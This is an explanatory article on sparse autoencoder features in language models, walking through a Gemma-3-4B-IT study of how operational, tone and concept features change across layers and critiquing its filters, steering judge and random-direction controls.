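# Operational, tone and concept features across the layers of language models

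## Layers, the residual stream and sparse autoencoder features

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. It computes each prediction in a stack of layers, passing a long list of unlabeled numbers from one layer to the next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the network uses them. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, splits the list at a given layer into features. Researchers label a feature by looking at which texts activate it and how the model's output changes when they strengthen or weaken it.

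Researchers can compare the features at a shallow layer with those at a deep one. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Are My Names*, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They describe the features about a quarter of the way through the network as mostly "operational", concerned with who will speak and what form of text is coming, while features for tone and subject matter became common only deeper. They sorted the features by their effect on the model's text and counted them. "Operational" is their summary of the early layer, not one of the categories in the count.

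### What a layer adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of that many dimensions. Every layer then changes the vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token position at a time, transforms what it finds there. Both steps compute a change and add it to the vector that was already there. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, a study of how models take on personalities, write the rule in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step:

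h′ₗ = hₗ + Attention(hₗ)

hₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector that enters layer l. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is a sum, so the vector that leaves the tenth layer is the token's starting vector plus twenty additions, one from attention and one from the MLP in each layer. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream, which does no processing of its own, as a communication channel between layers. One layer writes along certain directions, and another, possibly many layers later, reads from them. *Talking Heads* traces an example in two language models, where early layers write features into small subspaces of the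 stream and later layers read them.

Whatever a layer writes to the stream stays there to the end unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step) and some MLP neurons remove information by reading it and writing its negative.

Finding information at a layer does not show that the layer computed it. Izawa and colleagues prompted two models to show a trait, such as malice or humour, prompted them again to answer neutrally, and took the average difference between the internal vectors in the two conditions. The direction of this difference changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after one attention step (at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and then held steady to the final layer. Anyone who examined only the last few layers would find the trait's direction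 there and might credit those layers with it. But when Izawa and colleagues amplified the direction in the output of single attention and MLP steps, only the attention step where the sharp turn occurred strengthened the trait substantially, which ties the trait to that earlier step.

This is an old point in the field. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the many studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued what information could be extracted from a network's layers. They warn against concluding too much from the mere presence of information.

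### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons tend to be hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are active at once.

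A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover those directions. It takes a vector x from the language model, computes a list of feature activations f, and rebuilds the vector from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The list f has far more entries than x. Each entry is the activation for one column of W_dec, a direction that the SAE multiplies by the activation and adds when it rebuilds x. Danilov and colleagues use "feature" to mean one such direction together with its activation, which is never negative. Other authors call the direction a latent, to distinguish it from the concept it may or may not represent.

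With so many directions to choose from, the SAE could rebuild any vector in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The sparsity constraint narrows the choice. In the form that the Gemma SAEs build on, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the price of each one. The two terms pull against each other, because a reconstruction from fewer features is usually a worse one.

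The function σ decides which features count as active. Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and lets every positive value through, including weak ones that are mostly noise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced it with JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Training sets a separate threshold θ for each feature. Lowering the encoder's offset under ReLU would also suppress weak values, but it would make the SAE underestimate strong ones. JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, an earlier Google model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed vectors at least as faithfully as the other designs they tested at the same sparsity.

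A toy case makes this concrete. Take a stream with three dimensions and an SAE with four directions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- d₄ = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

Suppose that d₁ goes with formal writing and d₂ with dogs, that the encoder uses the same four directions, that the offsets are zero and that every threshold is 1. The model's vector is x = (3, 3, 4). Multiplying x by each direction gives 3, 5, 0 and 0.6. JumpReLU keeps the 3 and the 5 and discards the 0.6, so two features are active, and the decoder returns

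3 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 3, 4)

which is x exactly. The SAE has described the vector as formal writing at strength 3 and dogs at strength 5. With ReLU the 0.6 would have survived, and the decoder would have returned (3.48, 2.64, 4), a worse reconstruction that also uses one feature more.

Real SAE reconstructions are never exact. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. No feature captures the remainder, so a list of features always describes the layer only partially. Feature labels are also approximate. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the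 Golden Gate Bridge, but it was also weakly active on other landmarks, so its label describes its strong activations better than its weak ones.

### A separate dictionary for every layer

Researchers usually train one SAE per layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, and Danilov and colleagues took theirs from this set. The SAEs they used each have about 65,000 directions and a "medium" sparsity setting. According to Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page, this setting targets 30 to 60 active features, which is fewer than one in a thousand.

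A feature's number is only its position in one SAE's list. Danilov and colleagues connect feature 133 at layer 9 with writing in character, but feature 133 in the layer 17 SAE is a different direction, learned separately, and any resemblance would be chance. To find out whether a layer 9 feature is still present at layer 17, a researcher has to compare directions or activation patterns across the two SAEs.

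McDougall and colleagues found such matches when they tried to build a multi-layer SAE by joining single-layer ones. They kept picking up features from different layers that represented more or less the same concept, as one would expect if information persists in the stream. A single feature can also be spread over several layers, and single-layer SAEs then give an incomplete picture of it. Both problems affect any count of features by depth. The count at layer 17, for example, may include features that earlier layers wrote and miss some that no single layer holds in full.

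### Measuring and changing a feature

Danilov and colleagues use "density" to mean the percentage of samples in which a feature is active. A feature active in 3,000 of 7,500 samples has a density of 40%. Density doesn't measure how strongly a feature activates, and it depends on which tokens are counted. If activity at any token in a sample counts, a feature that is active at only one token of each answer and a feature that is active throughout can both have a density of 100%.

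Density shows when a feature occurs but not what it does. For that researchers intervene on the model while it runs. Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream at its layer, and Danilov and colleagues write it as

x ← x + α · m_f · W_dec[f]

where W_dec[f] is the direction of feature f, m_f is the highest activation that the feature reached anywhere in their data, and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α pushes against it. They apply the change at every token position and use coefficients of 2 and −2, relatively strong values that they chose to make the effects easy to read.

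In the toy case, suppose the dog feature has a peak activation of 6. Steering with α = 2 adds 12 to its current activation of 5, which turns (3, 3, 4) into (3, 10.2, 13.6) and raises the feature to 17, nearly three times its peak. A model steered this strongly may stop writing sensibly. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering of the residual stream made text incoherent but hardly changed scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, so an ordinary benchmark would not have detected the problem.

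Ablation removes only a feature's contribution. In the toy case, it takes the dog feature from 5 to 0 and leaves (3, 0, 0). Steering with α = −2 takes the feature from 5 to −7. This goes past removal to a value the SAE cannot represent, because its activations are non-negative. A steering result shows that a direction can produce an effect, whereas an ablation result shows how much the model relied on that direction in that text.

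### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

The logit lens needs no SAE. It takes the vector at a middle layer and applies the unembedding at once, as though the network ended there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, who trace the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, give it as

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) W_U

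where W_U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the usual rescaling. The model's real output has the same form, except that everything the later layers add goes into the bracket as well. On GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, the result is a series of guesses that settles towards the final answer as depth increases.

The logit lens works badly on some other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and in BLOOM and OPT 125M the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. They attribute part of the problem to drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently, while the unembedding fits only the last layer. Their tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, which makes the predictions much more accurate.

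Even a good lens reading supports only narrow conclusions. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a readable state as evidence about representation, not cause, and pairs every such reading with an intervention. The lens is probably weakest for the features discussed here, since a feature such as "a dog is speaking" need not favour any particular next word.

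Models also differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total. Gemma-3-4B-IT has 34 layers, and Danilov and colleagues studied layers 9, 17 and 22, at relative depths of 26%, 50% and 65%. McDougall and colleagues number layers from zero, which makes layer 9 the tenth. Counting from one would raise each figure by about three percentage points. Layers at the same relative depth in two models do not necessarily perform the same function. The sharp turn that Izawa and colleagues found comes at about 71% in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and at about 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32.

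### The Assistant and its personas

A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives, in any voice. Developers then give it post-training, which is further training on instructions, conversations and judgements of its answers, and it learns to respond as a coherent speaker. By default, that speaker is a helpful character called the Assistant. The "IT" in Gemma-3-4B-IT stands for "instruction-tuned" and means that the model has been post-trained. A persona is a speaker that the model is told to be, usually by a line such as "You are an English teacher" placed before the conversation. Danilov and colleagues used four personas: a teacher, a janitor, a factory robot and a dog. They also had the model write stories, which contain characters that the user does not address. The same 34 layers produce all of these voices, so the difference between the Assistant and the dog must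 appear somewhere in the residual stream, and an SAE may be able to detect it.

If the kind of feature changes with depth, the reason could be that runs of layers have separate jobs, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes for next-word prediction in general. But the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so the mix of features could also change without any such division of labour. A feature steered at layer 9 also passes through more of the network before it reaches the output than one steered at layer 22, and that difference alone might make early features look operational and late ones look like content.

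## How the Gemma study sorted features, and how the mix changes with depth

Danilov and colleagues started with about 69,000 features that were active at a few chosen tokens in Gemma-3-4B-IT and kept 529: 108 at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. Their conclusions about Gemma's early and late layers depend on both how they selected these features and how many remained at each layer. Feature 143 at layer 17, which makes the model comfort users and validate their feelings when researchers amplify it, passed every selection step, and its numbers illustrate how the steps work.

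McDougall and colleagues provided SAEs with the width and sparsity used in the study only at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Of these, Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29, where steering did little in early trials. The SAEs had extra training on Gemma's own replies to chat prompts, which suits a study of its behavior in conversation.

### The samples and the tokens

The researchers wanted text in which the speakers would behave as differently as possible, and they assumed that emotional messages would produce these differences. They based this assumption on *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally.

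Danilov and colleagues took 100 everyday passages and wrote 75 versions of each, combining 25 emotions with three targets. The user might feel the emotion towards the model, feel it about their own situation, or describe someone else who feels it. One passage concerns a broken luggage handle, and in a joyful version the user is thrilled that the airline has agreed to pay. Three settings make up the dataset:

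- In the Assistant setting, Gemma answers the 7,500 messages in its default voice.
- In the Roleplay setting, it answers 7,500 messages as each of the four personas, which makes 30,000 samples. Most of the messages are the same ones with a line such as "You are Jane, an English teacher" in front. Those aimed at the speaker contain details that fit the persona.
- In the Story setting, it writes 5,000 stories. Each mentions one of 200 everyday concepts and has a character who expresses one of the 25 emotions.

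That comes to 42,500 samples, each with 50 tokens of Gemma's output.

The researchers then recorded features at two groups of tokens. The "Boundary" group consists of the five tokens that separate the user's message from the reply in Gemma's chat format: a marker that closes the user's turn, a newline, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and a final newline. Earlier work had found that models store information for later use at such tokens, and Sofroniew and colleagues had found that the position just before the reply predicts which emotion the model will express. The "Personal" group consists of the word "you" in the user's message and the word "I" in the reply. These words can occur several times in a sample, so a feature counts as active if it fires at any occurrence. If a feature was active at several positions, the researchers used its statistics from the position with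 the highest mean activation.

At these positions, 11,755 features were active at layer 9 (roughly 18% of that layer's SAE dictionary), 31,357 at layer 17 (48%) and 26,364 at layer 22 (40%). Layers 17 and 22 therefore each started with more than twice as many candidate features as layer 9.

### Three filters

The opening filter removes features that are active too rarely. A feature needs a density of at least 40% at a Boundary token or 60% at a Personal one. Danilov and colleagues derive the 40% from feature splitting, the tendency of SAEs to divide one underlying feature among several directions, each of which then fires in only some of the samples. If the average split is into 2.5 directions, each should fire in about 1/2.5 = 40% of them. For pronouns, which occur about twice per sample, a 40% chance at each occurrence gives

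1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64

and they round this down to 60%. The figure of 2.5 is an educated guess. Nobody had measured splitting in these particular SAEs, and measurements on others range from about 1.5 to 3, which would put the Boundary threshold anywhere between 67% and 33%.

The "dataset samples" in the description of the 40% rule can't be all 42,500, because feature 17452 at layer 9 survived the filters even though it fires in all 5,000 Story samples and no others, which is only 11.8% of the total. The threshold presumably applies within a setting or a persona.

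The 40% floor also excludes features that respond only to narrow content. Each emotion accounts for 4% of the samples in a setting, each everyday passage for 1% of the Assistant samples, and each story concept for 0.5% of the stories. A feature that responded only to anger, or only to luggage, would therefore fail at every layer. The features that pass accompany a speaker or a setting across many topics. This is why a dataset full of emotions produced hardly any emotion features. For the same reason, a low count of subject-matter features at layer 9 does not show that the layer contains little subject matter.

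Next comes a filter against features that are active everywhere. For each feature the researchers compare its density in six categories: the Assistant, the four personas and Story. They measure how even the six densities are with normalised entropy, whose usual form is

H = −(1 / log 6) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the feature's density in category i divided by the sum of all six. H is 1 if the feature is equally common in every category and 0 if it occurs in only one. Features above 0.95 drop out.

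Feature 143 fires in 99.5% to 100% of the samples for the Assistant and each persona, and in 0% of the Story samples. Five of its shares are therefore almost exactly 1/5 and the sixth is zero, so H is log 5 / log 6, or 0.90, which is below the 0.95 cutoff. If the feature had also fired in more than about 17% of the stories, H would have exceeded 0.95 and the study would have discarded it. The filter can therefore keep a feature common to all five conversational speakers, but it discards any that is also common in Story, however important that feature is to the layer.

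The remaining filter tests whether a feature depends on exact wording. The researchers replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as", and the original story request with "Tell a story". They also removed the request and had Gemma continue a story that had already begun. A feature had to stay active in at least 40% of the samples under each change. Some story features met this threshold with the new request but not in the continuation, and the researchers kept these as "onset-only" features. They did not apply this filter to the Personal tokens, whose positions vary from sample to sample, so those features had one fewer filter to pass.

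### Steering and the judge

The filters select features by when they are active. To find out what the features do, Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma with them on 12 fixed prompts. Four prompts are questions about the Assistant's identity, four assign it a character and four are requests for a story. One of the characters is Lyra, an elven archivist who is not among the dataset's personas.

The model answered each of the 12 prompts three times with a steering coefficient of 2 and three times with −2. In each set of three, one run used temperature 0, which makes the output repeatable, and two used temperature 1, which lets it vary. This gives 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 steered generations per feature, in six groups of 12, one for each combination of coefficient and run. Another 36 generations without steering serve as a baseline.

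A second language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, read all 108 texts and acted as the judge. It was instructed to look for the single change that best ties the groups together, then list the generations that clearly show it. Without this instruction, it had tended to invent a separate explanation for each group. A feature stayed in the study if the judge listed at least 10 of the 12 generations in at least two groups. The researchers then inspected the judge's report on each remaining feature and labeled the feature by hand.

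The researchers checked the judge against human annotators. One annotator labelled 191 generations from 25 randomly chosen features, seeing the judge's description of the effect but not its verdict on each text. Measured against this annotator, the judge had a precision of 0.90 (90% of the effects it marked were present) and a recall of 0.98 (it marked 98% of the effects that were present). A second annotator agreed with the first on 93% of the texts. At that precision, a group with exactly 10 marked generations contains nine real cases on average, so some borderline features probably passed when they shouldn't have.

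This is good evidence that the judge can recognise an effect after someone has named it. It is weaker evidence that the name was right, because the annotators started from the judge's description. Danilov and colleagues make the same distinction and leave the question of whether an effect is specific to a feature to a separate test with random directions.

The prompts may also favour some findings. All four Assistant prompts concern identity, so they can show whether a feature changes how the model describes itself, but not whether it changes how the model explains a tax form.

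### Seven classes

Danilov and colleagues put a feature in one of four main classes if its typical effect was pronounced and consistent in at least four of the six steering groups:

- **Narrative** features make text more vivid and literary without fixing a style or theme.
- **Tone** features change the register, for example to formal, childlike or gritty.
- **Concept** features bring in a recurring subject, such as animals, teaching or heavy machinery.
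- **Assistant-inducing** features give other speakers the Assistant's habits or AI identity, or make the Assistant comment on the task instead of doing it.

Three more classes take the rest:

- **Structural** features affect paragraphing, punctuation or grammar.
- **Emotional** features are a small remainder from the emotional dataset.
- **Indistinct** features have effects that differ across at least three groups, or that are too weak for another class.

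Feature 143 went into the Assistant-inducing class, because a persona that it influences starts comforting the user while keeping its own identity.

The table gives the number of features in each class, with the share of that layer's surviving features in brackets. The study reports only percentages for the last three classes, so the counts marked with a tilde are those percentages multiplied by the layer totals.

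| Class | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 27 (25%) | 35 (16%) | 30 (15%) |
| Tone | 5 (5%) | 48 (21%) | 36 (18%) |
| Concept | 2 (2%) | 24 (11%) | 42 (21%) |
| Assistant-inducing | 8 (7%) | 5 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Structural | ~35 (32%) | ~52 (23%) | ~51 (26%) |
| Emotional | ~4 (4%) | ~7 (3%) | ~2 (1%) |
| Indistinct | ~28 (26%) | ~59 (26%) | ~41 (21%) |
| All survivors | 108 | 225 | 196 |

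A feature can belong to more than one class, so the columns add up to slightly more than the totals.

### Mostly addition

The percentages give the impression that one kind of feature replaces another. Narrative features fall from 25% of the survivors to 15%, while Concept features rise from 2% to 21%. The counts look different. Narrative and Assistant-inducing features, the two classes that have most to do with who is speaking and in what mode, add up as follows:

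- Layer 9: 27 + 8 = 35
- Layer 17: 35 + 5 = 40
- Layer 22: 30 + 2 = 32

Tone and Concept features add up to:

- Layer 9: 5 + 2 = 7
- Layer 17: 48 + 24 = 72
- Layer 22: 36 + 42 = 78

The sums are approximate because the classes overlap, but the pattern is large enough that this doesn't matter. The number of features for speaker and mode stays about the same with depth, while features for tone and subject matter are added. Narrative features lose share mainly because the total doubles. Only the Assistant-inducing class shrinks at each step, from eight features to two, a drop of only six features.

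One would expect addition, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. But Danilov and colleagues did not match features across the two SAEs, so the counts can't show that the 35 features at layer 9 are still there at layer 22.

Raw counts also depend on how many features each SAE uses at these tokens. Per thousand active candidates, Narrative and Assistant-inducing features do become rarer, falling from 3.0 at layer 9 to 1.3 at layer 17 and 1.2 at layer 22, while Tone and Concept features rise from 0.6 to 2.3 and then 3.0. The larger pool therefore can't account for the growth in Tone and Concept features. Splitting may account for some of it. Two of the features active for the dog persona at layer 17 are labelled "childlike", and the Assistant's list at layer 22 contains "casual", "enthusiastic" and "expressive" twice each. The number of distinct tones rises more slowly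 than the number of Tone features.

Between layers 17 and 22, the combined total of Tone and Concept features hardly changes, but Tone features fall by 12 and Concept features rise by 18. Most of the shift towards content happens by the middle of the network, and after that the kind of content changes from Tone to Concept.

### Where "operational" fits

Whether layer 9 is "predominantly operational", as Danilov and colleagues put it, depends on which classes count as operational, since none of the seven has that name. Narrative and Assistant-inducing features together make up only 32% of the survivors at layer 9. Adding Structural features raises the figure to about 64%, compared with 41% at layer 17 and 42% at layer 22.

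Including the Structural class is questionable, though. Its definition covers punctuation and grammar, which have little to do with who is speaking. Some of its features seem to start a story, since onset-only features fall into both the Narrative and Structural classes. But the class stays large throughout, at 32%, 23% and 26%, so it doesn't set layer 9 apart very clearly.

The onset-only features are perhaps the closest the study comes to measuring an operational class, because the researchers identified them by testing whether they depend on a request to start a story. They make up 61%, 60% and 59% of the features exclusive to Story at the three layers. This share barely changes with depth, though it should fall if such features belonged mainly to early processing.

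The counts support the weaker claim that layer 9 has few features for tone or persona-related content and deeper layers have many. "Operational" describes much of what is left at layer 9. The researchers also base the term on what particular layer 9 features do. Four of these make the Assistant appear in other speakers' text and have no counterpart at the deeper layers. The counts alone can neither confirm nor refute a reading based on what individual features do.

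### The newline before the reply

Most of the growth comes from a single token. The study reports how many of the surviving features belong to the final newline, the last token before Gemma starts its reply, and how many are most active at "you". The number of remaining features can be found by subtracting these two counts from the total.

| Position | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
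| Final newline | 18 | 83 | 90 |
| "You" in the user's message | 7 | 19 | 8 |
| Other Boundary tokens and "I" | 83 | 123 | 98 |

The total rises by 88 features from layer 9 to layer 22, and the final newline accounts for 72 of them, or 82%. The count at all other positions combined rises from 90 to 142, then falls to 106. Danilov and colleagues attribute the increase at the newline to the Tone and Concept features.

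The location makes sense because the model has to predict the first word of the reply at the final newline, so information about how to begin has to be there by the last layer. At the earlier Boundary tokens, the next token is a fixed part of the chat format, so it is trivial to predict.

The study shows that features for tone and content become common at the newline somewhere between layers 9 and 17, but the model may already have them at other tokens by layer 9. In a conversation that starts with "You are a dog named Poppy", a feature for dogs could be active at the word "dog" in the first few layers and reach the newline only later, when an attention step copies it there. If so, the difference between the layers reflects where information is at each depth as much as what kind of work the layers do. The researchers recorded no features at the word "dog". Recording them at every token of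 the prompt would show whether this copying happens.

The only two Concept features that survived at layer 9 are one for "dog", which is almost exclusive to Poppy, and one for "technology", which is almost exclusive to the robot. Each matches something in its persona's description, which fits the idea that some content appears early.

### Random directions pass the judge too

Strong enough steering in any direction will change a model's output, and a judge told to look for a coherent effect may find one. To test this, Danilov and colleagues generated 50 random directions for each layer. They scaled each one by a peak activation drawn from the real features, then used the same steering, judge and hand labelling as before.

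At layer 9, 36 of the 50 random directions (72%) passed the judge's test, compared with 30 (60%) at layer 17 and 20 (40%) at layer 22. These rates may be too low. The appendix on this control describes the rule as "more than 10" of 12 generations, whereas the main text requires at least 10. If the control used the stricter rule, more random directions would have passed under the main text's rule.

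So the 10-of-12 rule does little to separate real features from noise. The study reports how many features were left after the steering stage but not how many reached it, so we can't tell how much better real features do than noise.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason for the high pass rates. In its tests on 11 tasks with targets chosen in advance, random directions rarely succeeded under ordinary steering. The Gemma judge had no preset target and named whatever effect it found after reading the outputs, which made the test much easier to pass.

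The labelling by hand was stricter. This table compares real features with random directions, as a percentage of those that passed the judge.

| Class | Layer 9: real | Layer 9: random | Layer 17: real | Layer 17: random | Layer 22: real | Layer 22: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 25 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Tone | 5 | 8 | 21 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Concept | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
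| Assistant-inducing | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Emotional | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Structural | 32 | 19 | 23 | 10 | 26 | 5 |
| Indistinct | 26 | 69 | 26 | 77 | 21 | 85 |

Most random directions were Indistinct, compared with about a quarter of the real features. But at layer 9, random directions produced Tone effects (three out of 36, against five out of 108) and Concept effects (one out of 36, against two out of 108) about as often as real features did. The few Tone and Concept features at layer 9 could therefore reflect only the method's background rate.

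If the true number at layer 9 is close to zero, the contrast with the deeper layers is sharper than it appears from the counts, which strengthens the main finding. At layers 17 and 22 combined, Tone and Concept features make up about 150 of the 421 real survivors (36%), compared with five of the 50 random ones (10%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Narrative class is also well supported at layer 9. A quarter of the real features had Narrative effects, but none of the 36 random directions did. If random directions had these effects at the same rate as real features, the probability of finding none in 36 would be about 1 in 30,000.

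A sample of 50 random directions per layer is too small to rule out that Assistant-inducing effects at layers 17 and 22 are a by-product of a large push. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the effects are not a by-product, because no random direction at any layer produced one. But these effects are rare among real features too. If random directions had them exactly as often as real features do, the probability of seeing none would be about 6% at layer 9, 51% at layer 17 and 81% at layer 22.

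### Whether a claim about populations is enough

Danilov and colleagues reply that their main analyses don't require each feature to have a unique purpose. These analyses compare populations of features, so they depend on which effects appear, where, and in what proportion. The random directions differ from the real features in proportion and content. They also have no natural context in which they are active, and they never went through the filters.

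I think this reply would succeed for the overall trend if it came with an account of the labelling, because most of the sorting happens in that step.

The judge passes most random directions at layers 9 and 17, so the distinction between Tone and Indistinct features there depended mostly on the people who assigned the classes. Danilov and colleagues do not mention hiding from these labellers which directions were random or which layer a feature came from. A labeller who expects content at layer 22 might be more likely to see it there. Labelling the same outputs blind would remove this doubt and take little effort.

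Comparing proportions is still a reasonable way to use random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) did something similar in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, using Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They found that random directions are not a neutral baseline, since strong ones reduced the variety of words in the model's text by about a third. So they compared the kind of damage instead, at settings where features and random directions distorted the residual stream equally. Suppressing three related features together turned 7 of 72 answers into placeholder text, whereas random directions did so in only 6 of 2,400.

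The Gemma study's control matches the size of the push, but the study does not report how much the push distorts the residual stream at each layer. McDougall and colleagues note that a model's activations can vary in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so typical pushes at layers 9 and 22 may not be equally disruptive. This could partly explain why fewer random directions pass at greater depth.

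The population argument doesn't support claims about a single feature. Claiming that a particular direction makes the text formal requires evidence that other directions of the same strength don't, and the control provides little such evidence at layer 9.

### Thresholds, strength and data

A feature's class may also depend on steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose strongest activations suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model disclaimed in 87.5% of its answers to identity questions. At a medium positive strength, it switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those texts were fully coherent. At double that strength, the disclaimers were gone. A feature in Gemma-2-2B-it showed a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we". Under the Gemma study's scheme, such a feature might count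 as Assistant-inducing at one strength and as Tone at another. Danilov and colleagues used only one strength in each direction, and they say they analyse the direction and consistency of effects, not how effects vary with strength.

They also acknowledge that other thresholds or other SAEs could change the exact counts. The same procedure on a Llama model reproduced their main claims about feature populations, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one SAE family, but that test used the same thresholds. McDougall and colleagues released some Gemma SAEs in several versions that differ only in the random seed used in training. Repeating the count on those would show how much it depends on the training run.

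The data are synthetic, entirely in English and centred on emotional exchanges, with four personas and short replies. Two of the personas, a dog and a factory robot, have distinctive vocabularies, and Concept features with labels such as "heavy machinery" and "animalistic" reflect that choice. Four personas with similar vocabularies would probably have produced fewer Concept features at layer 22, so the size of the increase depends partly on the choice of personas.

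Three layers are also too few to show where the change happens. Tone features increase from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17, and the increase could happen gradually over the seven layers in between or nearly all at once. The study has no data on layers 0 to 8, so it doesn't show whether layer 9 is typical of early processing. McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs for all of these layers, in widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and counting the features in one of those sets would show whether the increase is gradual or abrupt.

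## Features that set who speaks and in what mode

Danilov and colleagues call layer 9 operational because it concerns "who will speak and what form of generation the model is preparing". The label mostly refers to two small groups of features in that layer. Four features bring the Assistant into a role or story as a commentator, and two others are active when the model writes as a character.

### Four features that bring the Assistant in

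One of the test prompts asks Lyra, the elven archivist, who she is. Without steering, Gemma answers as Lyra, who adjusts her spectacles and greets the visitor. When the researchers amplify layer 9 feature 17452, Gemma writes notes on the role instead of speaking as Lyra. The reply starts from "the assumption that you are Lyra", introduces an examination of her personality and intellect, and begins to list themes from her work.

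Three other layer 9 features have similar effects. Feature 3274 makes Gemma describe what portraying the persona would feel like, 14298 replaces the reply with a list of further options, and 25147 produces enthusiastic commentary that draws attention to the Assistant. In each case, the model talks about the task or the user's options instead of doing the task. The study calls these A-summon features.

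Strong steering might bring in the Assistant only because it garbles the instruction "You are Lyra", so that the model falls back on its default speaker. To test this, the researchers steered the model in longer conversations, after the persona had already replied. Three of the four features still brought in the Assistant. Feature 14298 did not, so it may only disrupt the original assignment.

The other three worked only if the steering overlapped at least part of a later user turn, not when Gemma was steered only while writing its own reply. These features therefore seem to act while the model reads a request. The researchers hypothesize that they are task features, which represent what the user has asked for. Under this hypothesis, strong steering would change the current task, so the model would stop building the persona and return to the Assistant by default. The features would not need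 to represent the Assistant to have this effect.

These features fire in contexts that fit this reading. Feature 17452 fires only in stories, and feature 3274 is active in 76% of Story samples but only 2% of Assistant samples. Features that represented the Assistant should be more active in Assistant samples. Pushing against feature 17452 also makes stories end abruptly, as one would expect if it supports story-writing.

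But feature 17452 is also active when Gemma writes ordinary stories, so at its normal strength it can't be making the model write notes about a story instead. The steering is far stronger than normal, and in a conversation with Lyra it adds a signal that never occurred in the study's persona samples. The result therefore shows what happens when the signal is much too strong or in the wrong place. A fairer test would copy the feature's normal activation from a story request into a persona conversation and see whether the model starts a story.

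*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) uses "task feature" more precisely. It studies tasks that Gemma-1 2B, an 18-layer model, infers from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word after seeing "hot → cold, big → small". Some features detected completed examples of the task, and others carried the task out. Steering worked best at layer 11 for the detecting features and at layer 12 for the executing ones. Removing the detecting features weakened the executing ones, which is evidence of a causal chain. There is no comparable evidence for the A-summon features.

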